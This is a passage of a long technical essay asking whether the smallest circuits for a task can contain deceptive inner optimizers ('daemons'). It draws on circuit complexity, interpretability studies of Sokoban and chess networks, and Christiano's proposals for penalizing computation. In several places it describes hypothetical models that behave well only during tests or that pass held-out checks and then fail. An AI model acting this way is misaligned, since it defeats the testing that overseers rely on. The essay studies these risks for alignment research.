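Hubinger's example was the task of finding the lowest point of a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly stepping downhill. Take f(x) = (x − c)², where c changes from input to input. The slope at x is 2(x − c). If we start at 0 and each step moves x downhill by a quarter of the slope, the distance to c halves every time, so ten steps reduce it about a thousandfold. A circuit for this needs ten copies of the step, however many functions it might receive. If it takes 160 bits to describe a function, a table of answers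 could need 2^160 entries. Hubinger would be surprised if anything beat gradient descent on the set of all convex functions, and he thought it would be hard to beat even on a large finite set.

This function also illustrates Shah's side, since its lowest point is c. If c is given in the input, a few wires to the output are enough. For ax² + bx + c with a positive a, the lowest point is −b/(2a), which takes one division and no search. Many convex functions have no such formula, and Shah agreed that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs. He still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics. He thought people resort to learning when they don't know enough about a problem to write those heuristics down. He also suspected that a general method for optimizing a fixed objective is very inefficient on inputs with any reasonable structure.

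### A crossover in invented numbers

Suppose storing the solution to one task takes 1,000 gates, and a learner that can handle any of the tasks takes a million. The two designs are the same size at 1,000 tasks, and the learner is smaller when there are more. Shah's heuristics are a third design; suppose they take 200,000 gates shared by all the tasks, plus 100 for each task. These numbers are invented.

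| Number of tasks | Table | Shared heuristics | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 210,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 |

The heuristics are now the smallest design from 223 tasks to 7,999, and the learner is the smallest only beyond 8,000. Hubinger's footnote is right that any design that grows with the number of tasks must eventually become larger than one that doesn't. But the learner isn't the only design that stays the same size. The formula −b/(2a) also works for any number of functions, so if it takes fewer gates than gradient descent for one function, it takes fewer for any number. The footnote therefore shows that a table isn't the smallest design when the tasks are varied enough, but it doesn't show that the smallest design is a search.

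### Almost every function needs a table

For most functions that take n bits and return one bit, storing the answers is about the best a circuit can do. There are 2^(2^n) such functions, because each of the 2^n possible inputs can have the answer 0 or 1. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most of them need about 2^n/n gates.

Claude Shannon counted circuits to show that most functions of n input bits need at least about 2^n/n gates. In a circuit with s gates, each gate has one of 16 types and takes its two inputs from at most s + n wires. Renumbering the gates doesn't change the circuit, so there are roughly 2^(s·log₂ s) different circuits. There are 2^(2^n) functions, so these circuits can cover most of them only if s·log₂ s is at least about 2^n, which requires s to be at least about 2^n/n. With 20 input bits, a typical function has about a million answers, one for each input, and needs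 at least about 52,000 gates.

*Separating Circuits* (2021) pairs this with Oleg Lupanov's 1958 theorem that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for *every* function of n bits. Lupanov's circuit is a compact table that splits the input bits into two groups, uses gates to recognise each pattern within a group, and shares gates between parts of the table. For almost every function, such a table is therefore close to the smallest possible circuit, and a circuit that searches could not be much smaller.

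Christiano's definition of a task allows errors, so an exact table may be more than a circuit needs. Shannon's argument also covers this case, as *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) explains. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, reaching an average reward of γ on a typical function takes about

γ²·2^n / log₂(γ²·2^n)

gates, up to a constant factor. With 20 input bits and a required average of 0.1, this comes to roughly 800 gates instead of 52,000. Another known construction needs only about that many gates for any function, so a search can't do much better here either.

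However, the tasks people care about are not typical functions, which have no pattern. Adding two ten-bit numbers also involves 20 input bits but takes only about 50 gates. Shannon's theorem doesn't identify a single function that needs a large circuit, and such functions have been very hard to find. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the best proven lower bound for a specific function as about 3.1n gates, where n is the number of input bits, and a recent preprint reports 3.5n.

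In November 2026, an OpenAI model went beyond such bounds with a result about checking whether all the numbers in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) extends the result to ordinary Boolean circuits with a computer-checked proof. The number of gates must grow faster than the list's length in bits, by a factor of at least some power of that length's logarithm. This is a theoretical breakthrough, but it still allows circuits only slightly larger than their input. For a task as complicated as naming birds from labelled photographs, nobody can yet rule out a shortcut that uses fewer gates than learning.

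### Where a table and a search tie

Searching tends to take fewer gates than storing answers when inputs are long and candidate answers are short. If the input has n bits, each candidate has k bits, and checking a candidate takes c gates, then a brute-force search takes about c·2^k gates, while a table can need 2^n entries. With 300 input bits, 20-bit candidates and 10,000 gates per check, the search takes about ten billion gates, and the table would be far too large to build. With 20 input bits and 300-bit candidates, the table has only about a million entries, but the search would be far too large to build.

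Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski had disagreed about whether a minimal circuit would run a search or store its results, and they compared how fast the two designs grow. Kosoy pointed out that a circuit can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with about t² gates. Demski concluded that the two designs roughly tie when both the search time and the table of stored answers grow exponentially with the length of the input. The smallest circuit runs the search if it is faster than that and stores the answers if it is slower.

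This is only a rough rule, because exponential growth can be fast or slow. Kosoy's conversion turns a search that takes 2^n steps into a circuit of about 4^n gates, which is far larger than a table with 2^n entries. The circuit and the table are about the same size when the search takes 2^(n/2) steps. With 40 input bits, that is about a million steps, and the circuit's gates and the table's entries each number about a trillion.

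The list of problems that seem to need exponential time can change. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for v variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δv) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that OpenAI had announced in October 2026 that one of its AI systems had disproved the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, then for any δ above zero, however small, some method takes no more than about 2^(δv) steps. By Demski's rule, the smallest circuit for large 3-SAT problems would then run an algorithm instead of memorising the answers, but that algorithm might look nothing like a search through candidates.

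Chess endgames show that the choice between searching and storing depends on what we are minimizing. When few pieces are left, a program can work backward from every checkmate to find the best result from each position. The program takes only kilobytes, while the databases it produces can take up petabytes. We would therefore choose the program if we wanted only a short description, but if we also valued speed, we might choose a mixture that stores the most common endgames in a few megabytes and computes the others on demand.

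A circuit can't run a computation only when it's needed, because the gates that handle rare endgames are present in every run. If those gates can also handle common endgames, storing answers for the common ones separately only makes the circuit larger, unless the stored answers help with the rest of the computation. The rules of chess never change, so the smallest circuit would also include the result of working backward from checkmate, in whatever form takes the fewest gates. But Hubinger's premise requires a task more like playing a new board game whose rules are given in each input. No database could be prepared in advance for that task, so the circuit would need a general method for working out how to play.

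### Searching on a fixed budget

*Risks from Learned Optimization* argued that selection for short programs favors search, because a search is a compressed policy. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, disputes this for ordinary neural networks, on the grounds that this kind of compression is attractive only if the amount of computation doesn't matter. For example, the shortest sorting program is probably one that shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which is too slow to be practical for all but short lists.

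A network has a fixed amount of computation per run. In the post's example, this is 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Computation used to test candidates can't be used to run a better policy. According to the post, training should therefore produce something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". This is close to Shah's view, but a fixed budget is a weaker condition than minimality because a network gains nothing by leaving part of its budget unused.

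Much of the discussion under the post was about what counts as a search. In the post, a search is a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses the word for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. People solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and they may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth calls this search, while the post's author calls it "not very search-like". Wentworth's kind seems to be enough for Hubinger's argument, because a circuit could arrive at a harmful policy without testing many alternatives.

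The post's author also saw little conflict with Hubinger, because the post is about what training usually produces, while Hubinger was asking whether a penalty on computation can rule out deception completely. He allowed in the post that search may do better where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. In the comments, he made a more specific prediction about AlphaZero, a game-playing system that combines a neural network with a separate tree search. He expected the network that proposes moves to do no searching of its own. Researchers have since looked inside networks of both kinds.

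### Planning inside trained networks

Nobody has shown that any of these networks is minimal. Designers chose each network's size before training it, and a much smaller network might play just as well without planning. But these networks show what kinds of search fit into a limited amount of computation.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They found that the network forms a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute.

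Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network builds its plan. For each move, the network runs three layers three times, for nine layers in sequence. Some of its internal values, the "path channels", record the direction in which a box or the player will later leave each square. Small filters extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so another path can replace it. When two good paths compete, the stronger suppresses the other.

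The researchers tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To check that the number of channels didn't alone explain the difference, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4.

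*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists four signs of planning in networks of this kind: they refine a plan over several rounds of computation, revise it when a route fails, extend it from both ends, and develop several partial plans at once. The Sokoban network does all four. A Boolean circuit that worked the same way would need a separate copy of each filter for every square in every round. But the number of copies depends on the size of the board and the length of the planning, not on the number of levels, so searching can take far fewer gates than storing an answer for every level.

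Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that its learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network takes whichever path connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one. It clearly compares plans, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, as the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires. Its preference for short paths comes from the speed at which paths grow, so no separate part scores them.

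In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero, without its separate tree search. The network has 109 million parameters and processes each position in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

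For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position and copied the network's information about one square from the altered position into the original. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Copying its information in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the right first move, on average, by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. A simple decoder could also read the second move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

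These findings count against the prediction about AlphaZero's network, at least in difficult positions. They are also relevant to Demski's suggestion that a small circuit would store the results of a search. Leela's network is trained to imitate the choices of a tree search, so storing compressed results would have been enough if they fit in the network, but the network does some of the looking ahead itself.

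Heuristics still strongly influence the network's moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers find the right move but the network outputs a different one. The look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favor safe play, even when the right move is a winning sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A network can therefore contain a working search that doesn't determine its output, so finding a search inside a circuit would not be enough to show that the search's objective controls what the circuit does.

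### Learning inside transformers

Hubinger's premise is about learning a policy during a run, which is more than planning moves in a familiar game. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, can learn a pattern from examples in their input without changing their weights. Several groups have argued that they do this by running an optimization algorithm internally.

The evidence is strongest for simple problems such as linear regression, which at its simplest is fitting a straight line to points. According to the review in *Context Collapse* (2026), transformers trained on such problems give answers close to those of gradient descent. In one simplified model, the best possible weights make a single layer carry out one step of gradient descent, and each additional layer can carry out another. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*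 (2025) proves that an L-layer transformer can match L steps of gradient descent on a linear model.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends the claim to improving a policy, which is closer to what Hubinger had in mind. But it guarantees that training finds the right weights only in a simplified setting, and only if training starts near those weights. These results show that transformers can contain optimization algorithms and that small ones sometimes learn them, but not that large language models learn from their input this way.

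This kind of optimization also may not closely resemble the dangerous kind. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a transformer may be minimizing the error of a regression, but say this isn't agentic behavior. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* would not call five steps of gradient descent very search-like either, because whatever sets up the starting point and the error signal solves most of the problem.

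*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) comes closest to testing the crossover between storing and learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and the network had to predict the next state in a sequence. It could either store all K chains, identify which one had produced the sequence and use the stored probabilities, or look back through the sequence and count how often each state had followed the current one.

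The first strategy is much like Shah's proposal of working out the task and then running the stored policy for it. It needs a shorter sequence to predict well than counting does, but each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so the network has more to store as K grows. The network stored the chains when K was small and counted throughout training when K was large enough. For values in between, it first learned to count and later switched to storage. Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold by which mechanism forms faster during training, and the upper one by the network's limited capacity to represent the chains.

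The upper threshold matches the crossover in the invented numbers more closely, since it depends on how much a network of fixed size can store. Above that threshold, the network learns from its input, as Hubinger expected, but it does so by counting and never searches through possible policies.

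## What would a precise statement and a proof need?

Nobody has proved either that minimal circuits are free of daemons or that any of them contains one, partly because the claim is still vague. In the comments under *Open question*, Sam Eisenstat, who worked on the mathematics of AI alignment at MIRI, had trouble seeing how to define "contains daemons" in a way that would allow a proof. Christiano replied, "I don't know what the statement of the theorem would be." He did not expect a clean definition of a daemon followed by a proof that some particular circuit has none.

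### The blanks in the theorem

The general form is easy to write down:

For every task in a class G, and every minimal circuit C for that task, C contains no daemon.

An equivalent statement, closer to Christiano's argument, is that if a circuit contains a daemon and reaches the required reward on a task in G, then some smaller circuit also reaches that reward.

Christiano would limit G to "generic" tasks, which leaves out ones like Ofer's, but nobody has said exactly which tasks are generic.

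A precise statement also has to specify whether it covers some minimal circuit or every minimal circuit, and which gates count toward size. In an earlier example, the OR gate and the XOR gate tied for smallest, but only one of them was right on the unseen input, so "some minimal circuit is safe" was true and "every minimal circuit is safe" was false. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) raises the possibility that a function's smallest circuits look very different depending on whether NOT gates count. Complexity theorists can usually ignore such conventions because they change a circuit's size by at most a constant factor, but a theorem about the smallest circuit has to account for every gate.

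### More optimization than the task needs

Eisenstat tried defining a circuit as containing daemons if it displays more optimization than the problem requires, and then gave a counterexample. The task is to predict, well enough, the behavior of a powerful agent with noise added. The smallest circuit won't store the noise, so it will pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the noisy agent does.

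Suppose an agent plays a game with ten legal moves in every position and always finds the best one. A noisy agent plays the same way, except that in 5% of positions a fixed table replaces its move with a random one. A circuit that always outputs the best move predicts the noisy agent correctly about 95.5% of the time, since a random move is the best one in a tenth of cases. If the task requires 95% accuracy, the circuit doesn't need the table, which for 20-bit positions would have about 52,000 entries and take many gates to store. The smaller circuit therefore plays better than the noisy agent it has to predict, even though it has no unnecessary parts.

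The definition also depends on what counts as "required". If "required" means the amount of optimization in the smallest circuit for the task, a minimal circuit cannot exceed it, and the theorem is true by definition. If it means the amount of optimization in the behavior to be predicted, the noisy agent is a counterexample to the theorem.

Eisenstat wanted a definition based only on inputs and outputs, because he expected that to be easier. But such a definition, like Hubinger's formal test for deception, would miss anything that depends on a circuit's internal structure, and Christiano's argument is about gates that a circuit doesn't need.

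### Parts that stop affecting the output

John Wentworth suggested setting daemons aside and starting with a process that tries to predict accurately and use little computation. The intuition about daemons seems to apply to this process too, since a smaller circuit could make the same predictions without the parts that do the optimizing. Wentworth thought those parts let the process adapt to different environments. In a stable environment the adapting should eventually stop, so after a warm-up period some chunk of the circuit would be mostly independent of the outputs, and we could remove it. Someone replied that this was "very close to formalizable".

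We can translate the idea to Boolean circuits, which have no warm-up period. If we can fix the wires leading out of a group of gates at constant values without changing the output on any input in the support, we can delete the whole group, so a minimal circuit contains no such group. This is slightly more general than the earlier result about constant gates, because the outgoing wires may carry changing values as long as the changes never affect the output.

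Wentworth's test works for a system that has finished adapting. The circuit that learns to name birds from labelled photographs has to adapt again on every input, so its output always depends on its learning machinery. The test therefore can't remove that machinery from circuits of this kind, which are the ones Hubinger's argument is about.

### Inferring structure from behavior

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), the alignment researcher Alex Altair looks for a proof that any policy that does well across a wide enough range of environments must be built roughly like an agent. A huge lookup table would be a counterexample, so Altair proposes limiting the length of the policy's description. This is close to Christiano's setting, though a limit on length is a weaker condition than minimality, and Altair's post outlines a plan for a theorem without proving it.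 If a theorem like this held for minimal circuits, it would count against the broadest version of Christiano's conjecture, because minimal circuits for varied tasks would have to contain agents.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem of this general kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent accepts a wide range of goals, including long sequences of subgoals, and achieves them with close to the best possible probability. The agent's choices alone are then enough to recover an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. The approximation improves as the agent handles longer sequences.

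The theorem holds for any system that behaves this way, minimal or not, including an enormous lookup table, because the proof extracts the model from behavior. It therefore doesn't show that the agent searches. It also doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own, as a daemon would, because the user supplies the goals.

### Obfuscation

If somebody supplied the definitions, the natural way to prove the theorem would be to describe a procedure that turns any circuit with a daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same task. Christiano pointed out that obfuscation is an obstacle to this. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function but nobody can work out how. In the earlier example of a circuit that behaves well only during tests, one gate carried the bit t, and we could find that gate and delete it. An obfuscated version could spread t over thousands of gates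 and mix it with values that change on every input. Christiano argued that if the obfuscation is secure, no efficient procedure can turn the obfuscated daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem.

A reader replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist. Obfuscation adds gates, so an obfuscated daemon is always larger than the plain daemon it came from, and it should be enough to show how to shrink the plain ones. Christiano agreed, and said this was why he thought the statement was true. But he didn't think a proof could treat obfuscated circuits as a special case, because they are only an example of how unreadable a circuit can be, and "not a natural kind". A minimal circuit might be just as unreadable without anyone obfuscating it, since one way to save gates is to make each gate do several jobs.

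A proof can establish that a smaller circuit exists without providing an efficient way to find it. The result about constant gates is an example. A circuit with a gate that always outputs 0 isn't minimal, but to find out whether a given gate ever outputs 1, we have to solve the satisfiability problem for circuits. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Obfuscation therefore rules out proofs that would provide an efficient way to find the smaller circuit, but leaves other proofs open. Even if we accept the reader's reply, we still have to show that a *plain* daemon is never minimal, and shared gates make this difficult.

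### Finite, but too many to search

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about the smallest circuit. The theorem says that no program can take an arbitrary program and decide whether the function it computes has some given property, unless every such function has the property or none does. It doesn't apply to circuits, because its proof relies on programs that may run forever and a circuit always finishes. A circuit with 300 input bits has 2^300 possible inputs, so in principle we could try them all. There are also only finitely many circuits of each size, so we could go through them in order of size, stop at the first one that reaches the required reward, and check whether it behaves in some precisely defined bad way. Even for programs, the theorem rules out only a general test. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about the shortest programs.

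The search is impractical. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* gives an upper bound on the number of circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. For circuits with ten gates and four input bits, the bound is about 1.5 × 10^19.

Computer scientists call the general problem the minimum circuit size problem, or MCSP. Given a complete table of a function's outputs and a number s, the task is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions* (Ilango, Loff and Oliveira, 2020) defines versions for functions with several output bits and for functions whose value matters only on some inputs. Christiano's tasks have both features and also allow errors.

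MCSP is in NP, because we can check a proposed circuit against the truth table. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, we give a reduction, which translates instances of a known NP-hard problem into instances of the new one. A randomized reduction may use coin flips.

| Version | What we know in advance | NP-hard? |
|---|---|---|
| MCSP | One output bit for every input | Unknown as of December 2025 |
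| Partial | One output bit for each input on a list | Yes, under randomized reductions |
| Multi-output | Several output bits for every input | Yes, under randomized reductions |

There is good evidence that the original version is hard too. According to Allender, Ilango and Vafa (2021), in *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size*, a fast method for MCSP would mean that secure one-way functions don't exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. But a proof that MCSP is NP-hard under the usual deterministic reductions would also separate the complexity classes EXP and ZPP, which known techniques could not do. *A Note on Avoid vs MCSP* (2025) reports that experts don't believe MCSP is NP-hard in that sense, though there is evidence that it is hard under broader kinds of reduction.

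*Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* worked toward a proof that MCSP is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, but OpenAI later disproved the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm behind the disproof, which solves 3-SAT with n variables in time that grows roughly like 2 to the power of n·log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than n, which contradicts the hypothesis, so hardness results that assumed it no longer establish anything.

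The hardness of MCSP limits the evidence about minimal circuits, but it doesn't prevent a theorem about them. Nobody can compute the smallest circuit for an interesting task and inspect it, and the minimal circuits that people can find by exhaustive search are far too small to contain a planner.

### A counterexample has to rule out every smaller circuit

We can prove that a circuit with a daemon is not minimal by showing that a smaller circuit does the same task. Proving that such a circuit is minimal requires ruling out every smaller circuit, which takes an exact lower bound on circuit size.

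Known lower bounds are far weaker. The bound of about 3.1n gates for n input bits applies to circuits that can use any two-input gate. For a more restricted set of gates, Kazuo Iwama and Hiroki Morizumi proved a bound of about 5n in 2002 (cited in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, 2026). The November 2026 bound for checking that all the numbers in a list are different was the first to grow faster than any fixed multiple of n. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading a proof about matrix multiplication. OpenAI had not pointed it out, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026).

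The exact form of the bound shows how little it can tell us about any particular circuit. For a list of 2^w numbers with 2w bits each, N bits altogether, Go Check Yourself proved that a circuit needs more than

(N·w^η − 3N) / 4

gates once w is large enough. The constant η is greater than zero, but nobody has worked out its value. If it were 0.01, the expression would be negative until w exceeded 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. No list that could fit in the universe is anywhere near that long.

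Researchers have made faster progress on algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes two proofs, by Anthropic and OpenAI, that such circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix need more gates than any fixed power of n. The permanent is like the determinant, but without the minus signs. A similar proof for Boolean circuits would be a step toward settling whether P equals NP (whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that a proof settling that question "is not far", while Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect one from AI soon.

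We might prove that P and NP differ and still know nothing exact about the smallest circuit for a given task. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* lists explicit functions with known lower bounds, and XOR is the only one for which anyone knows both the exact circuit size and what all the smallest circuits look like. Proving a counterexample to Christiano's conjecture would require similar knowledge of a much more complicated function, unless the proof were indirect. For example, one could try to show that *every* circuit that reaches the required reward on some task contains a daemon, without identifying the smallest circuit. Hubinger's argument is also indirect, but its premises still need a proof.

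### A familiar task with an unexpected answer

Matrix multiplication is a good test of intuitions about the most efficient way to compute something. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices computes each of the n² entries of the result separately, using n multiplications for each, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Most of his seven products contribute to more than one entry. Applying the method recursively to larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81.

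Further work lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by August 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). It can't be less than 2, since the result has n² entries, and many experts expected the true value to be exactly 2. Aaronson often heard colleagues say so with extreme confidence, but he was skeptical because he knew of no strong argument either way. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method has a lower exponent.

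The textbook method was far from optimal, and the experts' guess was too optimistic. We still can't tell from the exponent what the smallest circuit looks like. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the textbook method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's takes about 282 million. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, gives the new lower bound for a fixed size as n^(9/4)/2, which is about 3 million here, so the true minimum could be anywhere in a very wide range.

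Ilango and colleagues use matrix multiplication as a warning about how a proof could go wrong. Each output bit of a matrix product needs about n gates, but it doesn't follow that all n² of them need about n³, because the computations can share work. The deletion argument has a similar weakness when it treats the decision to perform well and the useful work as two separate computations, each with its own gates. Extending the argument would require showing that the decision still needs extra gates when the two can share work. No general principle guarantees this, and Strassen's method shows that computations that look separate can share a great deal.

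### Predicting with the smallest circuit

*A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, by Cole Wyeth and Carl Sturtivant, describes mathematically how minimal circuits behave as predictors. It rebuilds Solomonoff's theory of prediction with circuits in place of programs. A circuit always finishes, in time proportional to its number of gates, so the theory has no counterpart to programs that run forever.

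One formalization treats a string of bits as the output table of a function, so a circuit receives a position in the string and must return the bit there. A predictor sees the bits one at a time, finds the smallest circuit that agrees with all of them so far, and uses it to predict the next one. If several circuits tie for smallest and disagree about the next bit, the disagreement counts as uncertainty, not as an error.

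Each error forces the predictor to move to a larger circuit, because every circuit of the old size that fitted the earlier bits got the new bit wrong. The number of errors therefore can't exceed the number of gates in the smallest circuit for the whole string. The number of errors also has a lower bound, because correcting a circuit at a single position takes at most 2·log₂(n) gates, where n is the length of the string, so the smallest circuit can't grow by more than that after one error. For a string of 2^20 bits whose smallest circuit has 200 gates, the predictor makes at least 5 errors and at most 200.

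Wyeth and Sturtivant also consider strings from randomly chosen circuits. In the version they had in mind, a circuit has g gates with probability 2^−(g+1), and all circuits of the same size are equally likely. The chance of more than N errors is then at most 2^−(N+1), so more than ten errors would occur in fewer than one in two thousand cases. Half of the circuits drawn this way have no gates, which makes the guarantee less impressive.

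These theorems limit the total number of errors, whatever their cause. A harmful prediction by a daemon would count as one error, and the predictor would then switch to another circuit. That limits how often daemons can mislead the user, but a daemon that waits for an important decision may need to do so only once. The limit is also very loose for complicated tasks. If the smallest circuit for predicting a person had 10^15 gates, the limit would be 10^15 errors. To prove more, we would need to know which circuits fit the data at each stage and what they do on the next input, which again requires the missing definition.

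### Answering the known reasons for concern

Christiano's weaker goal is to show that the known reasons for fearing daemons don't apply to minimal circuits. This avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't require an exact lower bound or a definition that covers every possible daemon. But each argument for fearing daemons has to be precise enough that we can see which step fails for minimal circuits.

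The argument about Solomonoff induction fails at the step that assumes unlimited computation. But Hubinger's version reintroduces the preference for short programs inside the circuit, so we would have to answer it separately.

Wei Dai's argument about subgoals applies to minimal circuits, so stating the conjecture more clearly will not remove that concern. Christiano accepted this and wrote that the plausible version of his conjecture "involves something more specific than daemons".

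The remaining case is the downstream daemon. The deletion argument already covers it when the decision to perform well has its own gates and is the same for every input in the support. A more general proof would have to define that decision in a circuit where it has no gates of its own, then show either that a smaller circuit can do without it or that keeping it takes no extra gates.

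## Can a penalty on size reach the searches inside a circuit?

If the search inside Hubinger's circuit always returned the smallest policy that fits the examples, the deletion argument would apply to that policy too. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* attributes its counterexample to the circuit having no incentive to search this way, and calls the missing property "forwarding the guarantee". A preference is forwarded if the systems it selects apply it in their own searches. Hubinger asks which training processes produce models that would themselves use the same training process. After 2019, this became the main open problem for anyone who still hoped to prevent deception by penalising computation.

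Exact forwarding of a preference for small circuits would require the circuit to find the smallest policy that fits the labelled examples. This is the partial version of MCSP, which is NP-hard under randomized reductions. A circuit that solved this problem on every run would need enough gates to do so, while one that accepted the first decent policy could be much smaller. Penalizing the circuit's size therefore works against selecting small policies inside it. Most proposals involve less exact forwarding, or a different preference that might reproduce itself.

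Forwarding would also leave Wei Dai's argument untouched. The smallest policy for picking nourishing food may still seek sweetness.

### Rewarding a safe search

When Christiano accepted Hubinger's argument in June 2021, he added that the search for small circuits might still not be the cause of the problem. If so, developers could penalise computation when they train a model, and also reward the model for penalising computation in its own searches.

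His example starts with an imagined "safe" search, in which developers divide a model into two parts and heavily penalise computation in one of them. Suppose this works as well as ordinary training and never produces deception. The developers use it to train a model, M, that forecasts distant events. M searches for another model, X, that fits a small set of training data, and then reports X's forecast. But M's search is unsafe, so X may be treacherous, doing well on the data that M sets aside to test it and failing only on the developers' own test.

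Nobody can check a long-range forecast directly, so an evaluator with AI assistance has to judge it by how M produced it. The best evidence for the forecast is that it came from X, which fitted the data. M could instead have run a safe search, found a model X* that also fits the data, and reported X*'s forecast. If the evaluator understands the reasons for searching safely, they will trust X* over X whenever the two disagree. M's reward depends on the evaluator's judgment, so training pushes M toward safe searches.

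Christiano limited the example to low-stakes settings, where no single error is a disaster, and called the result a mundane solution to an exotic problem. His post *mundane solutions to exotic problems* applies similar reasoning to a model that changes its behavior because it believes this will make training work worse. An overseer as capable as the model should be able to use the same information to make training work better. Christiano added that he couldn't be very comfortable with this reasoning because the abstractions are so shaky.

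The forecasting example also requires the evaluator to know which search M ran, since M could describe a safe search and run an unsafe one. Also, a minimal circuit only has to reach the required level of reward. Suppose forecasts from unsafe searches earn 0.90 on average and forecasts from safe ones earn 0.95, but a safe search takes more gates. If the required level is 0.90, the smallest circuit runs an unsafe search. The evaluator's preference for safe searches affects which one the circuit runs only if the required level is above 0.90.

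Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether a penalty on computation could work recursively in this way. But he found the idea plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't put people off such penalties.

### Running many programs at once

James Lucassen, with Hubinger as his mentor, spent the summer of 2022 looking for a preference that forwards, and reported that roughly none of his attempts worked. He started from Hubinger's argument that a fast search tends to find simple programs. Lucassen suggested that a simple search also tends to find fast ones, because running all candidates in parallel is simpler than storing a list of the ones that never finish. A preference for some mixture of speed and simplicity might therefore reproduce itself.

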